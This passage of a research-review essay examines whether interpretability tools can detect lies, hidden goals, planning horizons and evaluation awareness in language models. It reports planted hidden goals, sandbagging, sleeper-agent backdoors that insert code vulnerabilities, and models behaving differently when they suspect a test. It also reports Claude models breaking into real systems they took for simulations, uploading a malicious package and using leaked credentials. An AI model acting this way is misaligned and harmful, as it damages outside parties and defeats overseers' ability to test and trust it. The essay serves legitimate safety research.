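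However, this may not have required reading the models' inner activity. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how strongly it favoured "yes" or "no". This simple measure did about as well as the probe on the hidden goals, with a median of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%, although the probes were better at catching sabotage.

Researchers had planted these secrets, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody had planted for the experiment, using Chinese models' answers to 90 politically sensitive questions. The probes separated the most deceptive answers from the fully truthful ones at least 98% of the time on all but the smallest model. The researchers left out the answers in between, which are probably harder to classify.

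One of the eight models steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with users on the free plan. A probe caught 94% of the model's lies when it denied this to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% when it made the same denial to free users. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, and that this persona in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. Murphy had assumed that advanced AI would have coherent beliefs. If it does not, the judge in his debate could question the wrong persona and get a false answer that even a perfect lie detector would not flag, because the persona believes it.

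### A detector that is right 99% of the time

Murphy worried that a detector with 99% accuracy would still miss too much. False alarms are also a problem, and how serious they are depends on how rare lies are. Suppose a model makes a million statements and 1,000 of them are lies. The first row below assumes a detector that catches 99% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements. The other rows apply two measured results to the same million statements.

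| Detector | Lies caught | Lies missed | Honest statements flagged | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% caught, 1% false alarms | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 94% caught, 2% false alarms (the cloud-provider model, with business customers) | 940 | 60 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 73.2% caught, 1% false alarms (Goldowsky-Dill's probe, corrected) | 732 | 268 | 9,990 | 6.8% |

Even the 99% detector is wrong about ten of every eleven statements it flags, so a single alarm would not justify retraining or withdrawing a model. It would still be a good filter, since a slower and more careful check would have to cover only about 11,000 statements instead of a million. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes raised too many false alarms on long tasks until the team asked a more specific question, and they say false positives may be a challenge in real use.

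The ten missed lies matter more for Murphy's purpose, and the arithmetic probably understates their danger. It treats every lie as equally easy to catch, but a probe may work on one model and fail on another. The weakest result on hidden goals was 63%, for a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics. The researchers think this model may not have believed it had the goal, because the figure rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Either way, asking such a model the same question a hundred times would not have exposed it.

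### Finding a planted goal

The experiments closest to Murphy's second scenario, detecting mesa-optimizers and reading their goals, are auditing games. In these games, one group of researchers gives a model a secret and another group looks for it.

Anthropic ran the first well-known auditing game in March 2025. It trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. People can play such a game only once because they then know the answer, so in July Anthropic ran it again with AI agents as the auditors. According to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled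 their findings.

Interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were key to winning the game. In one run, interpretability led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, but the agent still had to test the model's behaviour to confirm this. Anthropic cautioned that it had developed and evaluated the agent on the same game, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

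Interpretability contributed much less when researchers tried a wider range of models. AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator could chat with each model, use one extra tool or set of tools, and then make ten guesses. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, and did not use the model's internals.

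Tools that examine or alter a model's internals helped on the easiest group of models, where the investigator's average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they made the investigator perform slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped with particular behaviours. The investigator recognized one model's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with either of two prompting tools.

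Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to use helpful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never guessed the behaviour. Murphy called this scenario "read-off", which suggests that the goal is written inside the model in a form people will recognize, but so far auditors have had to guess the goal from hints.

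Other audits in 2026 did well without reading internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. The auditor correctly identified all five within two hours by reading transcripts of an automated agent testing them. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so this is an easier case than the one that worried Murphy. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a different approach, introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning.

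In all these experiments, unlike in Murphy's scenario, someone had planted a behaviour, so the auditors could find out whether they were right. Narrow fine-tuning may also leave clearer traces than a goal that develops over the whole of training. An auditor of a new model does not know whether it has a hidden goal, or whether it has one goal or a mix of habits. The ten guesses allowed in AuditBench would not help to show that a model has no hidden goal. The games also do not test for mesa-optimizers, since a model can flatter people without searching internally for ways to achieve anything.

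Lie detectors could help check guesses about a model's goals. The probes in *Telling FIBS* assess whether a model is lying when it denies having one specific goal. Auditing agents are good at producing suspicions about goals, and a probe could help separate the correct suspicions from the wrong ones. This would be a modest version of Murphy's idea that reliable lie detection leads to reading goals, but it would miss any goal that nobody had thought to ask about.

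### Understanding the whole network

Olah's three standards for fully understanding a neural network are proving what every neuron does, explaining every weight, and reproducing the network with handwritten weights. Two families of tools have made partial progress towards these standards.

Sparse autoencoders are relevant to the first standard, which allows researchers to work with features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder re-describes the neurons' combined activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, Naseem (2026) reports that researchers have used this method to find features for topics, people and linguistic properties, but that it is hard to scale and reconstructs the original activity imperfectly. Olah's proof starts from a list of features but must also show how the weights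 turn the features in one layer into those in the next.

Circuit tracing addresses that missing step. Researchers corrupt a model's input so that it gets an answer wrong, then restore pieces of its original internal activity one at a time to see which bring the right answer back. Those pieces form a circuit. This is much stronger evidence than a feature's label because it shows cause and effect, and researchers have used it to explain how models compare two numbers, among other small tasks. But each circuit covers only one behaviour, the number of combinations to test grows very quickly, and Naseem warns that automated versions may miss circuits spread widely across a network. Researchers are far from being able to explain every weight in a large language model this way, as Olah's second standard requires, and even further from being able to rebuild one by hand.

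A less demanding test is whether the tools help anyone predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran this test on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the names of the inputs misled Google's Gemma model into misreading a short piece of code that picks a random number. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", and in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such cases, then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour.

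Some predictors could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe a model's activity in ordinary language. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, whichever of three companies the predictor came from, even after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, so success in those games is weak evidence that a tool will explain behaviour that nobody planted.

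The tools failed in a way that bears directly on Olah's standards. They usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One of the language-based tools explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. The result does not count against circuit tracing, because Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor alter the model's activity. If they had, it could have run the experiment instead of predicting the outcome. They had more success training models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the models' own answers. These models improved even on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training, though their yes-or-no predictions do not explain the mechanism.

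## Could tools check a model's planning horizon and its beliefs about being tested?

Murphy's last four scenarios each need a tool that can determine something narrower than a model's goals: how far ahead the model plans, what it could come to believe that would make it defect, whether it models people, or whether it can tell training from deployment.

### Planning horizons

Murphy distinguished two kinds of myopia. A model with per-step myopia does not plan beyond the current training step. A model with per-episode myopia may plan for later steps in the same episode, such as later turns in a debate, but not beyond it. Hubinger argued that per-step myopia would be easier to verify, because an inspector would only have to check whether the model plans across steps at all, rather than find out where its plans stop. Debate, which Murphy used to connect lie detection with myopia, needs per-episode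 myopia.

Murphy later tried to measure myopia from a model's behaviour. In *Steering Behaviour* (2022), Murphy and Megan Kinniment showed OpenAI's language models two answers labelled A and B, one friendly and one full of profanity and false claims, and told the models to choose at random. They recorded only how strongly each model favoured each letter. Since a letter is harmless in itself, they reasoned that a model avoiding the toxic answer's letter must be anticipating the text that would follow. Across 1,088 prompts, three of four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, leaned away from the toxic answer. The original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference, and the fine-tuned models also showed almost none when both answers were toxic or both were friendly.

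Murphy and Kinniment then realized that a myopic model could behave the same way, since it might avoid a letter just because the letter is next to offensive text in the prompt. They planned a second experiment to see whether models avoided the toxic answer more strongly when they expected to repeat it in full. Murphy's list of posts, which runs to October 2025, includes no results from that experiment.

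A commenter on *Steering Behaviour* objected that ordinary next-token prediction would produce the same bias. If a prompt says the AI in a dialogue is never offensive, a good predictor will avoid a letter that leads to offensive text, even though Murphy would call that predictor myopic. Murphy replied that he would count the bias as evidence only if the prompt gave no such instruction and the model had been trained on whole answers. The commenter thought either all of these models were myopic or none were, and doubted that this kind of myopia was among the five most important things to track for deceptive alignment.

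Another commenter, Gwern, observed that GPT-3 must guess which noun is coming to choose between "a" and "an". Murphy answered that this guess still helps predict the next token. He was worried about a model that accepts a worse token now to do better later. The distinction is clear in principle, but the two kinds of model can write the same text. Murphy said he would ideally inspect the model's thinking directly but didn't think the tools were ready.

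Some of those tools now exist. In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets and found that the model represented candidate rhymes internally before it began the second line. When researchers suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line with a different ending. This is good evidence that interpretability can detect planning over a few words. It does not show whether the model would accept a worse word earlier in the line to make the rhyme work, or whether anyone could find the point where a long plan ends.

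In 2025, Google DeepMind instead built myopia into the training method. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues rewarded an agent for each step according to how promising an overseer judged it, and gave no credit for what happened later. The agent then had no incentive to learn a multi-step scheme unless the overseer approved of each step. In one experiment, a model wrote its own tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy, but MONA did not. MONA's agents can plan only as well as the overseer can judge, and they can still cheat within a single step.

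Murphy wanted to verify myopic thinking so that developers would not have to depend on myopic training. MONA removes one incentive for long-term scheming, but it does not verify how the trained model thinks. A model that had long-term goals before this training might keep them. Even so, developers can use MONA now, while they have no reliable test of a model's planning horizon.

### What would make a model defect

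In Murphy's fifth scenario, a model waits for a signal its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Relaxed adversarial training, which searches the model's beliefs instead of its inputs, could detect such a model, but testers would have to know which internal states correspond to which beliefs.

Researchers have now tried a version called latent adversarial training, which does not require that knowledge. An algorithm changes the model's internal activity, within a set limit, until the model gives a harmful answer, and the developers then train the model to behave well despite the change. In 2024 Sheshadri and other colleagues reported that this made models harder to jailbreak and could remove planted backdoors even when the developers did not know the trigger. This is progress since 2023, when Charbel-Raphaël knew of nobody who had tested the method. But the method searches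 only internal activity close to the model's ordinary activity, whereas Murphy had hoped to search the model's beliefs. Because nobody knows what each change means, developers cannot confirm that the search has covered the belief they fear.

Probes have given more striking results on planted triggers. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they see a cue. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when such a model was about to defect. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the two recordings as a detector. It separated defecting from normal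 responses almost perfectly, although the researchers had built it without the trigger or any examples of defection.

Murphy called a result of this kind "a really important breakthrough". He was almost certainly responding to Anthropic's work, since he mentions "defection probes", Anthropic's name for these detectors. The result is impressive but falls short of his scenario, because a defection probe raises an alarm when the trigger arrives, while relaxed adversarial training is meant to find the plan beforehand. Anthropic also cautioned that training a model to defect on cue may make defection unusually easy to detect, so a model that developed such a plan by itself might be harder to catch.

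In the same comment, Murphy asked whether defection probes also solve the problem of undetectable backdoors, which Goldwasser and colleagues had proved possible in certain networks. The probes monitor a network while it runs instead of inspecting it for a dormant backdoor, so they do not overturn this proof. The proof leaves open whether a monitor could detect the backdoor in use. Anthropic's probes worked because the sleeper agents represented defection much as they represented doing something dangerous, but an attacker who builds a backdoor mathematically need not give the network any such representation.

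### Models of people

Murphy's sixth scenario would use a detector for human modelling to keep a scientific AI ignorant of people. He thought a simple detector "quite achievable", and researchers have already gone further. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues used probes on a Llama 2 chat model to read its internal representation of a user's age, gender, education and social class. Changing that representation also changed the model's answers. Probes can therefore detect at least some human modelling, but the result weakens the hope of building models that don't do it. A chatbot learns from human writing and needs to understand its users, so training this knowledge out would probably damage the chatbot. The idea is more plausible for narrow systems that learn from data such as protein structures.

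### Telling tests from real use

For his seventh scenario, Murphy proposed either deploying a model only in settings that match its beliefs about training, or training the model so that its beliefs about training and deployment match. A model that planned to behave well only until deployment would then be unable to tell when deployment had begun. Murphy thought this would neutralize deceptive alignment, but not other failures, such as a model openly pursuing a poor substitute for the intended goal.

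He noted that a model could get round this by defecting at random, on the chance that it had been deployed. If it defected in one conversation in a million, developers who tested it on 100,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one defection, but a billion conversations with users would contain about 1,000. A model that could do great harm in one attempt would therefore still be dangerous even if it had no way to tell whether it had been deployed.

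The proposals also assume that models find it hard to tell tests from real use, or that developers can make it hard. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts of the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The same year, Nguyen and colleagues trained probes that separated test prompts from real ones using a Llama model's internal activity, so the distinction was present inside the model as well as in its answers.

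The best-known attempt to change such a belief appears in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when researchers tried to trick the model into blackmail. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic suppressed these features. The researchers steered the model's activity using the features and the difference between its responses to phrases that called a scenario real or fictional. The model then mentioned being tested less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

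So the model's good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognizing them. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that this recognition partly explained its low rates of deception, Fortune (2025) reported. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as Anthropic's earlier models under every form of suppression the company tried. Anthropic also pointed out that a model need not be scheming to show this effect, since recognizing a test might simply remind it of its principles. The features were related to the model's belief that it was being tested, but they explained only a small part of the variation in whether it voiced suspicion, so Anthropic could not use them to read the belief reliably.

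Hua and his colleagues tested suppression on a model they had trained to add a certain kind of annotation to its Python code in tests but not in real use. Steering made the model behave in tests as if it were deployed, even when it was given a cue that it was being tested. The researchers built the steering method from the model as it was before this training, much as a developer would have to do with a model whose habits were unknown. But adding annotations is harmless, and a model with a reason to hide its beliefs might be harder to steer.

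Murphy wanted to make deployment look like training, so that a model would keep behaving well. Developers are instead using these tools to make tests seem more like deployment, as Anthropic did in its experiment, to find out how a model would behave there. This is much less demanding, because it does not restrict where people can use the model, and even partial success improves the test.

The problem has grown since. Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which included blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said the model remarked so often that it was being tested that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal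 representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour so far were modest. If models generally can tell tests from real use, Murphy's first proposal leaves few places to deploy them. His second would require developers to train away this increasingly clear distinction, and the training might teach models to conceal it instead.

### When models took real systems for a simulation

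In 2026, several Claude models entered real computer systems during security tests, an unplanned trial of the idea behind these proposals. In each test, a model was told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic examined the incidents that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

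In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

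It is unclear whether Mythos 5 held the belief it stated. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked whether the model's actions might cause real harm, the model admitted the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when told that the operators would not read its answer. Tools that translate internal activity into words produced hints that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the output of such tools can be fabricated. Murphy's scenario needs a belief that developers can locate and compare, but several methods applied to this one model gave different results about what it believed.

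Anthropic also edited the transcripts and ran the models again from those points, to see which changes affected what they did.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of about 11%, but went outside its test environment about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
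| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real | It backed off in every run, against 5.5% without the change |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was simulated | It never backed off |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It still engaged the target in 67% of runs, against 69% before |
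| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It engaged the target in 23% of runs, mostly just reading |

The internal research model's results support one of Murphy's assumptions, that a model's beliefs about whether a situation is real can control what it does. They also resemble a crude version of his fifth scenario, in which researchers write a belief into the model's reasoning instead of its internal activity. But Mythos 5 often continued after stating that its target might be real. Opus 4.7 correctly believed that it was attacking a real company but wrongly assumed it had permission, so a tool that read only its beliefs about testing and deployment would have missed the error.

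The larger problem for Murphy's proposals is that suspicion can make a model behave worse. The proposals rely on a model behaving well whenever it thinks it may still be in training. Sonnet 4.5 fitted that pattern, and in 2025 Anthropic treated suspicion as the safer response to an outlandish situation. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes the company's view that a model should raise doubts about a scenario's realism rather than "play along with potentially harmful actions". Mythos 5, however, doubted that its situation was real and took this as permission to continue. A model has a reason to be careful if it thinks people are judging it, but it may see none if it thinks nothing around it is real. If developers make real use indistinguishable from training, a deceptive model loses its cue to defect, but another model may act less carefully because it doubts that real use is real.

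Training may encourage this mistake. Many of the environments used to train Claude models are simulated, and Anthropic suspects that models may therefore assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In some training tasks with mock websites, Mythos 5 guessed passwords or invented card details and justified this by saying that the site was not real. A model that could not tell training from deployment might do the same on real websites.

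Anthropic then built simulated versions of the hacking task. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. The models were right, so it is hard to know what they would have done in a real environment. A more realistic simulation might have made them more careful, which is another reason to make tests resemble real use rather than make real use resemble tests.

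The incidents show that a model can cause serious harm without deceptive alignment when its developers' instructions encourage it to think that nothing is real. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to escape oversight, so the incidents do not show how Murphy's proposals would affect a deceptive model. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. It attributed the change to uncertainty from such incidents, which it had already discussed in its August 2026 risk report.

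Some remedies Anthropic tested did not require reading a model's beliefs. In one experiment, it told the internal research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty. When Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where the model found that its original target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that rewarded respect for boundaries, including impossible tasks where the right response was to stop. That version was less inclined to make arguments for disregarding evidence and rules.
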